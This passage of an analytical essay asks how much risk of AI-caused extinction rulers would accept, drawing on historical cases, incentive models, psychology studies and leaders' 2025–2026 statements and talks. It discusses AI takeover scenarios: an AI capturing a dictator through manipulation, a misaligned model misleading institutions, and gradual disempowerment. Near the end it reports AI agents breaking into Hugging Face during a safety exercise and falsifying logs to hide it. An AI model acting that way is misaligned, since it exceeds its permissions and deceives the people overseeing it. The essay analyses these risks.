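- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. He mentioned a hostile AI as one of the disasters that people around him discussed.
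- Peter Thiel, an investor, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 and later planned a large lodge there. The local council rejected the plan in 2022. Many stories called it a bunker, but the application was for a lodge.

Many other stories about secret bunkers are unconfirmed, and they often come from companies that sell bunkers. None of the confirmed cases shows that an executive has taken greater risks with AI because he has somewhere to hide.

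According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told colleagues at a meeting in 2023 that OpenAI would definitely build a bunker before it released AGI, and that going inside would be optional. Hao explains that he expected governments to want the technology badly, so the scientists who made it would need protection. There is no public evidence that OpenAI built the bunker. If Hao's account is right, Sutskever was worried at least partly about the kind of conflict between states that Rendall and colleagues describe, and not only about an AI turning on its makers.

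A private shelter could help in a riot, a blackout lasting a few weeks, or a nuclear war in which the bombs fell far away and the main danger was fallout. It could also help in a pandemic if nobody inside was already infected. It would be of little use against a direct nuclear strike, years of famine or, as Beckstead argued, a hostile AI that could search for survivors.

The owner of a private bunker would also have less authority than a president. The writer Douglas Rushkoff has described a meeting with five very rich men, one of whom had nearly finished his own bunker and wanted to know how to control his guards after the disaster. They considered putting secret locks on the food, or making the guards wear disciplinary collars. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now.

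## What rulers stand to lose besides their lives

The reply's third premise is that rulers value survival roughly as much as citizens do. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but staying alive is worth more to some people than to others. A ruler with a firm hold on office has power to lose as well as life, and so may be more careful than the citizens. A ruler who expects to be dead or in prison by next year has much less to lose.

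### A takeover that spares the citizens

An AI system could take control of a state without killing many people. If its goals required only the army, the power stations and the data centers, it might leave ordinary life mostly alone. People living under a dictatorship might barely notice, since they already had no say in the government. The dictator, however, would lose the power he had spent his life getting. He might also be the first person the system killed or locked up, because he would be well placed to organize resistance.

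Suppose a citizen would lose 0.2 and the ruler 0.6 in such a takeover, and success would be worth 0.1 to each. The citizen would accept a 33% risk of takeover, but the ruler would accept only about 14%. The ruler's political bias is a third, which is below 1, so the ruler is more cautious than the citizens would like. If the ruler instead gained five times as much as the citizen, as in the earlier examples, the bias would rise to about 1.7 and the ruler would again accept more risk than the citizen.

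In his book *Nexus* (2024) and in an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators have special reason to worry about AI because an autocracy is easier for it to capture than a democracy. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier, he says, but their own subordinates could overthrow them or turn them into puppets. One of his examples in the book is Sejanus, the commander of the emperor Tiberius's guard, who gained enormous power by controlling what the emperor heard. An AI system that ran a dictator's surveillance and wrote his briefings would be in a similar position. Tiberius eventually had Sejanus killed, but an AI would be harder to discipline because fear and punishment do not work on bots, as SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* explains.

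Harari imagines a dictator whose security algorithm wakes him to warn that the defense minister is about to assassinate him, and to request permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator refuses and the warning is true, he dies, but if he agrees to every such request, the algorithm is effectively in charge. Harari says that to take control of an autocracy, an AI needs to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". In the United States, it would also have to deal with Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies.

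This comparison would be weaker if Congress, the courts and the governors all relied on the same two or three AI models for research and drafting. They can check a president partly because different people inform them. A misaligned model could mislead all of them at once, and having many institutions would then help much less. A dictator, meanwhile, could set several AI systems to watch one another, as dictators have long set the secret police to watch the army, though this would work only if the systems did not share the same flaws.

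Harari accepts that AI also threatens democracies, because bots could drown out the public conversation that democracy depends on. He adds that AI could make a centralized state work better than the Soviet Union, whose officials could never analyze all the information that reached them. In his earlier essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, he warned that liberal democracy had depended on technological conditions that might not last. A dictator could reasonably conclude that AI is both a danger to him and the best tool he has ever had.

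A ruler captured by an AI system might not suffer much, because the easiest way to run a state through one man is to leave him in the palace. Kant's monarch could keep his dinners, his hunting and his country houses, and sign whatever the system put in front of him. The prospect would frighten a ruler who wants to make the decisions much more than one who wants to live in luxury.

### Losing control slowly

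While Harari's dictator loses his power to a particular system, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control of their states without any AI system seizing it. It argues that states serve people reasonably well largely because they need workers to tax, soldiers and police to keep order, and officials to apply the law. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and these people can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it.

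AI could remove each of these needs. If machines produced most of the wealth, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would lose little by neglecting its citizens' education. Automated surveillance and weapons could stop a protest before it became dangerous. AI systems could draft and interpret laws that few people understood. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between states would drive the change, since a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind.

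Their closest existing example is the "rentier state", which lives on revenue from something like oil and depends less on taxing its people. Political scientists disagree about how much harm this does. Michael Ross found that oil tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found no such general tendency. Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

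Kulveit and colleagues say that high-level decisions might end up disconnected from "citizens and even politicians", but they do not say who would lose influence first. Citizens probably would, and much of what they would lose, such as the power to strike, protest or withhold taxes, is power over the ruler. An AI official is attractive to a ruler because, if successfully controlled, it does not build its own following or refuse orders on principle. The example of oil states, whose rulers have often used oil money to stay in power, suggests that rulers gain while their citizens lose.

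Unlike oil, AI might eventually make a ruler's decisions for him. A ruler who follows its advice on every law and military plan may find that overruling it is no longer practical. By then he may have nobody left to help him, because the officers who could have switched it off for him could also have staged a coup, and he may have replaced them to prevent one.

The order in which rulers and citizens lose power determines when a ruler has reason to stop. If citizens lose their influence in five years and rulers lose theirs in thirty, the early years will look like success to the ruler, and an old ruler may not expect to live to see his own loss. If the ruler would lose control first, as in Harari's example, his interest in preventing it is at least as strong as the citizens' and comes sooner. Voters can remove an elected leader long before AI makes her irrelevant, so she may have less personal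 reason to care about either loss.

### Rulers with little left to lose

The calculations so far have assumed that a ruler who refuses a gamble keeps the life he has. Many rulers cannot count on that. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans model two leaders bargaining over something both countries want. Each leader also cares about staying in office and about what happens to him if he loses it. A concession that would do little harm to the country may do great harm to a leader if it would lead to the loss of his office and then his life. A leader is willing to concede more to avoid a war when his tenure depends less on the outcome and when the consequences of losing office are milder.

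Goemans and two colleagues built Archigos, a dataset of national leaders since 1875 that records how each one left office and whether exile, prison or death followed within a year. Leaders who leave under the normal rules are usually safe, while those removed by a coup or revolt often are not. Debs and Goemans found that how long democratic leaders stayed in office depended relatively little on how a war turned out, and that these leaders fared relatively well after losing office. Differences among autocracies in these two respects also helped predict which of them went to war.

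Two leaders who failed abroad show the contrast. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister in January 1957, after the Suez crisis, and later received an earldom. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military government, lost office within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982 and later went to prison for mishandling it. These are only two cases, and fear of punishment may not explain the whole difference in the statistics, because people who take power by force may be more willing to fight for other reasons.

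Such fear could change how much risk of extinction a ruler would accept. Suppose a ruler who refuses to gamble on AI has some chance of being overthrown and killed. A successful gamble would make him completely safe, but a failed one would kill everyone. The table gives illustrative figures for the highest risk of extinction he would accept if success brought him only safety, and if it also added 0.5 to the value of his life.

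| Chance of death if he refuses | Value of refusing | Highest risk if success brings only safety | Highest risk if success also adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 20% | 47% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 90% | 93% |

The third column always equals the first. A ruler who cares only about his own life will accept any risk of killing everyone that is smaller than the risk he already runs. He may value being alive just as much as any citizen does. The trouble is that refusing the gamble leaves him with only a small chance of it. (If his enemies would imprison him instead, and a life in prison were worth 0.4 to him, the 60% in the third row would fall to 36%.)

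Fear of losing office can therefore make a ruler more or less willing to gamble. It restrains a ruler who would be safe if he did nothing, because a failed gamble might bring him down, but it encourages one who is already in danger. Threats to leaders' lives, such as those American planners made in PD-59, could also encourage a leader to gamble if he came to think that an attack would come whatever he did.

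The obvious remedy is to make losing office less dangerous. A dictator who can retire safely has less reason to gamble, but offers of safe retirement have become harder to believe. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities became less likely to go into exile after 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London. Making retirement safer for such leaders also has a drawback, because punishing them may deter others from committing atrocities.

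### Castro's letter

In the early hours of October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro went to the Soviet embassy in Havana to write to Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador reported in *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee* (Alekseev, 1962) that Castro stayed until seven, dictating the letter again and again. Castro saw only a 5 in 100 chance that the United States would not attack.

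Castro's *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) described two possible attacks within the next 24 to 72 hours: air strikes on certain installations or, less likely in his view, an invasion. He wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must not let them get into a position to strike it first with nuclear weapons. That, he wrote, would be the time to eliminate the danger, however horrifying the decision. The wording was so roundabout that Alekseev asked him whether he meant the Soviet Union should launch a nuclear strike first. Castro said he did not want to say it directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should be ahead of them".

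Khrushchev was alarmed because he thought Castro, in desperation, had suggested starting a nuclear war. *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev* (1962) compares Castro to a peasant in a poem. A hired hand saves the peasant from a bear by killing it with an ax, and the peasant scolds him for ruining the bearskin. In his reply to Castro of October 30, published in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), Khrushchev wrote, "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die", and warned that Cuba would have burned first.

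Castro wanted the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons first, but only after an American invasion, which he thought less likely than an air attack. Readers still disagree about what he was asking for. The titles of two accounts, Deseret News' *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (1990) and Center for Free Cuba's *OTD Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022), contradict each other. The second is closer to the truth but leaves out the condition that the United States invade first.

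Castro later suggested that the translation might have misled Khrushchev. According to Alekseev's *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), he told Castro at the time that it was correct, but in 1992 he said that the embassy's Spanish had been imperfect. The copy in the Russian archive is, if anything, milder than the published translations of the Spanish. In the Russian copy, Castro speaks of "considering" the elimination of the danger, while in the published translations he says that this would be the moment to eliminate it. The Cuban writer Regina Coyula, in *He Failed to Immolate His People to End Yankee Imperialism*, also rejects the idea that Castro expressed himself badly, because leaders choose their words precisely in such letters.

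Blight and Lang (2018), in *Dark Beyond Darkness*, argue that Cuban leaders believed the island was doomed and wanted to turn a meaningless slaughter into a glorious martyrdom. Castro's letter does not mention martyrdom, which comes from the commentary they print between its paragraphs. In the letter, he wrote that he would hope for peace until the last minute. But his later words support much of Blight and Lang's reading. In a letter of October 31, quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, he told Khrushchev that the Cubans knew a nuclear war would have annihilated them, and that this had not led them to ask him to withdraw the missiles. In 1992 he said that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to the idea that "we would disappear".

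Castro also said in 1992 that he had been certain an invasion would lead to nuclear war. He had good reason to think so. Blight and Lang report that the Soviet Union had 162 nuclear warheads on the island and that its forces were ready to use the short-range ones against invading troops. If Cuba was going to be destroyed anyway, a Soviet strike on the United States would not make its fate any worse. Castro was in much the same position as a ruler in the bottom row of the table, except that his whole country shared it. Khrushchev could still save his own country, and he chose to.

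It is hard to say whether Castro disagreed with his own citizens, because nobody asked them whether they would rather lose the missiles or risk annihilation. When Khrushchev wrote that some Cubans had opposed withdrawing the missiles, Castro told Alekseev that the whole Cuban people opposed it. Alekseev blamed this opposition partly on the Cuban leaders, who had not explained the Soviet decision to the public. When Castro was asked about his recommendation in 2010, he said that "it wasn't worth it all", according to AFP's *Castro regrets moves in 1962 missile crisis* (2010).

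### Hitler's demolition order

Castro wanted to defend his revolution, and he hoped until the end that he would not have to. Adolf Hitler's order of March 19, 1945, is a darker case. Soviet armies had reached the Oder, about 40 miles from Berlin, and American troops had crossed the Rhine when Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply facilities in Germany that the enemy might use. People later called the order the Nero Decree. If officials had carried it out fully, millions of Germans would have had no power, transport or food supply after the war.

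Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had just given Hitler a memorandum arguing that the economy would collapse within weeks and that the government should preserve what people needed to live. By Speer's account, Hitler answered that if the war was lost, the people would be lost too. He reportedly added that there was no reason to worry about what they would need for even a primitive existence, because they had proved to be the weaker nation and the best of them were already dead.

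Historians distrust Speer, who had strong reasons to present himself as the man who saved Germany from Hitler. In 2003 Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to another memorandum, written on March 18, 1945, in which Speer proposed sending every available soldier to a last defense on the Rhine and the Oder. That would have killed a great many Germans. Hitler's demolition order also had a stated military purpose, which was to weaken the enemy, and armies have often destroyed what they could not hold. If we had only the text of the order, we might conclude that Hitler was still trying to win and did not care how much harm that did.

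But evidence from other sources supports Speer's version. In November 1941, when Germany still controlled most of Europe, Hitler told the Danish and Croatian foreign ministers that if the German people ever became too weak to fight for their existence, they should perish. The journalist Sebastian Haffner used these remarks in *The Meaning of Hitler* (1978) to argue that Hitler deliberately turned on Germany once it had failed him. Haffner may overstate how deliberate this was, since Hitler also kept hoping that the Allies would fall out. Still, the remarks make it quite likely that Hitler said something close to what Speer reported.

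Hitler had little to lose by then. He had no children, he could expect the Allies to execute him if they caught him, and he killed himself on April 30. The order failed largely because most Germans wanted to live through the defeat. Speer worked against it, as did factory managers, local officials and army officers who did not want to destroy their own towns. Kulveit and colleagues' point about human officials applies here, because a ruler in Hitler's position whose demolition squads were obedient machines would not have needed anybody's help.

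### Children, causes and a place in history

Unlike Hitler and Castro, most rulers are not desperate. Many also care about people or things that will outlast them, and extinction would destroy these too. Children are the clearest example, as the votes of legislators with draft-age sons suggest.

Children can make even a desperate ruler more careful. Suppose that the ruler with a 60% chance of being killed cares as much about his children's lives as about his own. If his enemies would leave the children alone, refusing the gamble is worth 1.4 to him (0.4 for his own life and 1 for theirs), while a successful gamble is worth 2. He would then accept up to a 30% risk of extinction, half of what he would accept if he cared only about himself.

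But a ruler's enemies sometimes kill his children too. The Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II of Russia, his wife and their five children in July 1918, more than a year after he gave up the throne. If the ruler in the example expects his children to share his fate, refusing is worth only 0.8 in total, and the risk he would accept goes back up to 60%. Founders of dynasties may have a further reason to gamble, since losing power would also deprive their children of it.

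People can even harm their children believing they are protecting them. Joseph Goebbels was Germany's chancellor for one day after Hitler's death. On May 1, 1945, he and his wife Magda had their six children killed and then died themselves. She had written to her adult son that the world after Hitler and National Socialism would not be worth living in. She seems to have thought that the cause mattered more than her children's lives, or that they could not have a good life without it.

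A cause can also restrain a ruler. Khrushchev was as sure as Castro that communism would triumph, but he concluded that communists should lose as little as possible now in order to win more later. They differed partly because Khrushchev's side could expect to have a future if it avoided war. A ruler who thinks history is on his side can wait, but one who thinks a rival's AI will soon defeat his cause forever may feel, as Castro did, that he has nothing to gain by waiting.

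Ambitious rulers often want a place in history, which should make them especially afraid of extinction, because it would leave nobody to remember them. Khrushchev told Castro that the survivors of a nuclear war would have blamed their leaders for not preventing it. The prospect of blame evidently bothered him, but it deters a ruler only if there would be survivors and he respects their judgment. Hitler also cared about posterity. The day before he died, he dictated a political testament that blamed the Jews for the war and predicted that National Socialism would rise again. A ruler like that can destroy his country and still expect later generations to admire him.

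## What rulers believe about their own danger

The reply's fourth premise is that rulers know the danger. A ruler's decision depends on what he believes he would lose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this when they say fear will restrain only leaders who understand the threat.

Suppose that an AI project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that success would add 0.1 to the value of anyone's life, ruler or citizen. Everyone should then accept odds of catastrophe no worse than 1 to 10. The actual odds are 1 to 9, so nobody should want the project. But a ruler who thinks the risk is 1% puts the odds at 1 to 99 and goes ahead. His mistake has the same effect as a political bias of 11, even though he gains no more than anyone else and may care deeply about his citizens.

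### Three ways to underrate the danger

A ruler could make at least three different mistakes:

- He may underrate the chance of disaster, for instance because he thinks the engineers already know how to make AI systems do what they want.
- He may overrate people's control over the AI. He accepts that a system might turn against its makers but assumes that somebody could switch it off.
- He may overrate his own protection, for instance by trusting a bunker that would not save him.

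These mistakes compound. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a system will turn against its makers and a 75% chance that nobody could then stop it, which makes the overall risk of extinction 30%. Suppose also that the ruler values his life at 1, that success would add 0.1 to that value, and that each mistake halves one of the numbers he has to consider. A ruler who overrates his protection thinks he would lose 0.5 instead of 1.

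| What the ruler gets wrong | Perceived risk | Perceived loss | Average gain | Average loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 1 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Chance that the system turns on its makers | 15% | 1 | 0.085 | 0.15 | Refuse |
| Chance of stopping it | 15% | 1 | 0.085 | 0.15 | Refuse |
| His own protection | 30% | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 | Refuse |
| Chance of stopping it, and his own protection | 15% | 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.075 | Accept |
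| All three | 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.0925 | 0.0375 | Accept |

In this example, he still refuses if he makes only one of the mistakes, but he accepts if he makes any two.

Correcting each mistake requires different evidence. If engineers catch a model deceiving them, the ruler learns that systems can turn against their makers, but he may also conclude that engineers will catch the ones that do. A failed attempt to shut a system down would be better evidence about whether people can control it. Neither event would give him much evidence about whether his bunker would protect him.

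### Experiments on power and risk

Psychologists have tested whether power itself makes people underrate danger. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies. In some, the researchers measured how powerful people generally felt. In others, they primed people with the idea of power, meaning they put it in people's minds before a task. A common way to do this is to have people write about a time when they had power over someone else.

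Anderson and Galinsky found that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and more inclined to take them. In one study, people primed with the idea of power were more likely to choose unprotected sex. In another, people who felt more powerful in a face-to-face negotiation took the risk of revealing more about what they wanted. The researchers' analysis suggested that power increased risk-taking by making the risks look smaller, which is the mistake most relevant to how rulers judge their own danger.

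*Illusory Control* (2009), by Nathanael Fast and three colleagues, including Galinsky, reports experiments on power and the sense of control. In one, 38 people recalled having power, being in someone else's power, or something neutral. They could then win $5 by predicting the roll of a die, and they chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with 69% of the neutral group and 58% of those who had recalled being powerless. In another experiment, people playing a manager felt more control than those playing a subordinate, even over outcomes a manager could not affect.

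The die result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the difference between the powerful group and the neutral one was about four people. People may also want to roll a die because it is more fun than watching, not because they expect to win more often. In 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it did improve their chances. They did not study power, but their results make the die a doubtful measure of what people believe about their chances.

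Other results from priming power have replicated poorly. One team reported that priming people with power improved their golf and darts so much that the average primed player would have beaten about three-quarters of the other players. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* repeated the work and found little or no effect. Lammers and colleagues, including Galinsky, defend the method. They found that recalling power affects people more when the memory comes easily, so an experiment may fail if its participants struggle to think of an example.

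The most useful test of power and risk is Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues' *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (2021), an online experiment with 1,632 people. The researchers worried that participants in power studies were guessing the purpose and behaving as they thought powerful people should, so they compared priming people with the idea of power to giving them a small amount of real power. In groups of seven, one person divided lottery tickets among five others while the seventh only watched. The person dividing the tickets could not keep any and received the same fixed payment as the observer.

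Priming made more people guess the hypothesis. Power also slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but it had no significant effect on either of two choices involving real money. This is a serious problem for the earlier findings, because a ruler's choices have real consequences.

Even if the laboratory effect is real, it may not apply to rulers. A 2006 press release on Newswise acknowledged that Anderson and Galinsky had studied students, but said the findings applied to powerful people in general, including heads of state. But a student who spends a few minutes remembering a time he was in charge is in a very different position from a president who has given orders for years. The president also has advisers who can correct him, though they may flatter him instead.

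A better reason to expect overconfident rulers, which does not depend on priming, is that people often reach the top of a state by taking several large risks and winning. If 1,000 ambitious politicians each take five gambles with even odds, about 31 will win all five by luck alone, and each will have what looks like excellent evidence of good judgment. Rulers are also used to armies and ministries obeying them. They are often right to think that they control events, but the habit of thinking so could mislead them badly about a misaligned AI.

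### Convenient beliefs

A ruler who would gain a lot from an AI project has a motive to believe it is safe. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, showed how such a motive can work. Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They read the same documents, guessed what a judge had awarded, and then tried to agree on a settlement. They could earn a bonus for guessing accurately.

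Students who knew their side before they read the documents failed to settle in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for students who learned it afterward. Knowing what they wanted to find seems to have changed how the students read the evidence, despite the bonus for accuracy. Like the first group, a ruler always knows his side before he reads a report on the safety of his own AI project.

Fear can also distort beliefs. Jan Engelmann and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024) that people were worse at recognizing a visual pattern when it meant that they might get an electric shock, especially if the pattern was hard to make out. Fear of extinction may therefore not make rulers careful, because a frightened ruler may deal with his fear by deciding that the danger is not real.

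A ruler with more to gain needs less self-deception to reach the answer he wants. Suppose the best evidence puts the risk of extinction at 40%. The citizen in the original example, with a gain of 0.1, would have to believe the risk was below 9.1% to accept it. The ruler, with a gain of 0.5, would only have to persuade himself that it was below 33%. He could easily find slightly more optimistic experts to listen to, since even the heads of AI companies give very different estimates.

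But the same motive can make a ruler overestimate the danger. If his country is losing the AI race, a general slowdown would help him, so he has a motive to believe the experts who recommend one.

### What leaders have said

Donald Trump has been the most dismissive of the leaders whose countries have large AI industries. Asked about his concerns in September 2026, he replied, "No, I don't have any", according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). His priority was staying ahead of China. A few days later he called fears of imminent human extinction a hoax, Geo News reported in *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). He also said the only guardrails AI needed were a smart president and the United States itself.

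Trump's remarks express two separate beliefs. He calls extinction a hoax, which implies that the chance of disaster is close to zero. He also relies on a smart president, which assumes that a president could keep a dangerous system under control or regain control of it in time. If both beliefs are wrong, he is making two of the mistakes in the table above.

Trump was a little more cautious at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19. He said that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Trump at APEC Summit Opposes Global Regulation of AI*. In the same speech he rejected any global regulation that could restrain AI. He had sounded much more worried as a candidate in February 2024, when he told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, though he was talking largely about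 faked videos.

Xi Jinping talks about the danger more readily. In April 2025 he told the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. In Shenzhen he told Trump that their countries should work together to make sure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents the two leaders' remarks as contrasting approaches to governing AI.

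In his best-known comment on AI, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in the field would become the ruler of the world. He also mentioned threats that were hard to predict, and said he would not want anyone to have a monopoly.

European leaders have come closest to endorsing the warnings. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated in a major speech a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The following month Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European leaders talked much more about investment. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that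 the European Union was again calling for global rules the week Trump said he had no concerns.

These statements don't reliably show what the speakers privately believe. A president who feared AI might still sound calm to avoid alarming investors or encouraging a rival. A Chinese leader might call for joint safety measures without fearing AI at all, because a slowdown would give Chinese companies time to catch up with American ones.

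We rarely hear rulers talking among themselves. In September 2025, an open microphone caught Xi and Putin, both 72, chatting on their way to a military parade in Beijing. Putin's interpreter talked about replacing organs again and again, and perhaps even achieving immortality. Xi answered that some people predicted humans might live to 150 this century. Neither mentioned AI. The exchange suggests that they would like to live a long time, which gives them a reason to fear extinction but also to want the medical advances AI might bring.

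### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments' actions can be better evidence of what rulers believe than the rulers' statements. On September 25, 2026, at the end of a visit by Xi to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The name shows very little about whether the two rulers take superintelligence seriously, because the term can refer to quite ordinary AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, they had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

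Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and cyberattacks by groups outside any government. Arab48's *Washington and Beijing Open a Channel for "Superintelligence" Incidents* (2026) points out that the White House document did not explain how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents it would cover.

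The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more details on November 10. He said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough. Only days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's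 access to AI technology. The two men were due to meet again in December at a summit in Miami.

The military agreement is only weak evidence that either ruler fears extinction. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ruler who thought AI would never threaten humanity would still want to decide for himself whether his country goes to war.

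Trump's two positions are also more compatible than they look. Someone can think extinction is a hoax and still expect an AI agent to shut down a hospital or break into a government computer. An incident channel makes sense for a ruler who expects accidents he will survive. But it may be no substitute for taking the risk of extinction seriously, because the two countries can report every accident to each other and still keep building more capable systems.

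The US-China talks on AI might do more to change beliefs than to restrain anyone directly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the talks could help both governments understand the risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Such reporting would be useful even without a treaty, because a ruler who hears about AI mainly from people selling it may never learn how often it goes wrong.

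Trump seems to put a lot of trust in personal relations. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he told Xi in Shenzhen that they were never going to have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A good relationship between two rulers could help prevent a war over AI, but it would not restrain a misaligned system.

### What citizens think

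Americans are more worried than their president says he is. In June 2025 the polling company YouGov found that 43% were concerned that AI might end the human race, up from 37% that March. Gallup found in the spring of 2025 that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. (The institute campaigns against the AI race, so the wording deserves some caution.)

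These polls don't measure how much risk people would accept. Someone may be concerned about a 1% risk and still think it worth taking, and pollsters seldom describe what people might gain. Respondents also give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down. But the polls suggest that an American president and the average citizen could disagree about AI even if they stood to gain and lose the same things.

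In China, the leader may be more worried about AI than the public is, the reverse of the United States. Xi talks about losing control of AI, while Trump dismisses the idea. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. However, people who trust AI may still think it could cause extinction, and people in an authoritarian state may give pollsters cautious answers.

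There is less evidence about legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign was collecting supporters rather than surveying opinion, and well over a thousand other members of the two houses had not signed. Constantin also reports that American lawmakers were calling for limits in September 2026. These legislators may be more worried than their colleagues, or just more willing to say so.

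### Reagan and *The Day After*

A leader's beliefs about a catastrophe can change, but it is hard to prove what changed them or what difference it made. Ronald Reagan is the usual example. On October 10, 1983, more than a month before it was broadcast, he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) called it very effective and said that it "left me greatly depressed".

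Reagan had known for years that nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, so the film probably taught him no new facts, though it seems to have made the danger more vivid. But he concluded in the same entry that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Gizmodo takes this to mean that the film only confirmed his existing policy.

Reagan's diary for November 18, two days before the broadcast, supports both readings. That day his defense secretary and his top general briefed him on the plans for a nuclear war, and he found the briefing very sobering. He also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that Americans should tell them nobody intended one. But he called the film propaganda and planned to use it to argue for his government's existing policies.

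The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan reversed his approach to Moscow by January 1984 because he had come to fear that a confrontation could get out of control. *Cold War Termination*, in American Foreign Relations, says she lists the film among several causes, along with the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983. Others think Reagan remained a hard-liner and simply accepted the concessions Mikhail Gorbachev later offered. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives more credit to the protesters and other critics of the arms race, and says American officials listened to them.

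Reagan had also said in April 1982, 18 months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The film probably strengthened a fear he already had, but it would be too much to say that it caused the arms treaties, the first of which he signed in December 1987. A ruler who became equally frightened of AI might likewise decide that his country needed more of it as a deterrent.

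### The incidents of 2026

Leaders in 2026 had real incidents to learn from, rather than only a film, as Reagan had. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. They then tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account relayed by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

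This is good evidence against two of the mistakes described earlier. The agents did something nobody had asked for, and the company running them failed to contain them. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a company's computers is a long way from killing everyone.

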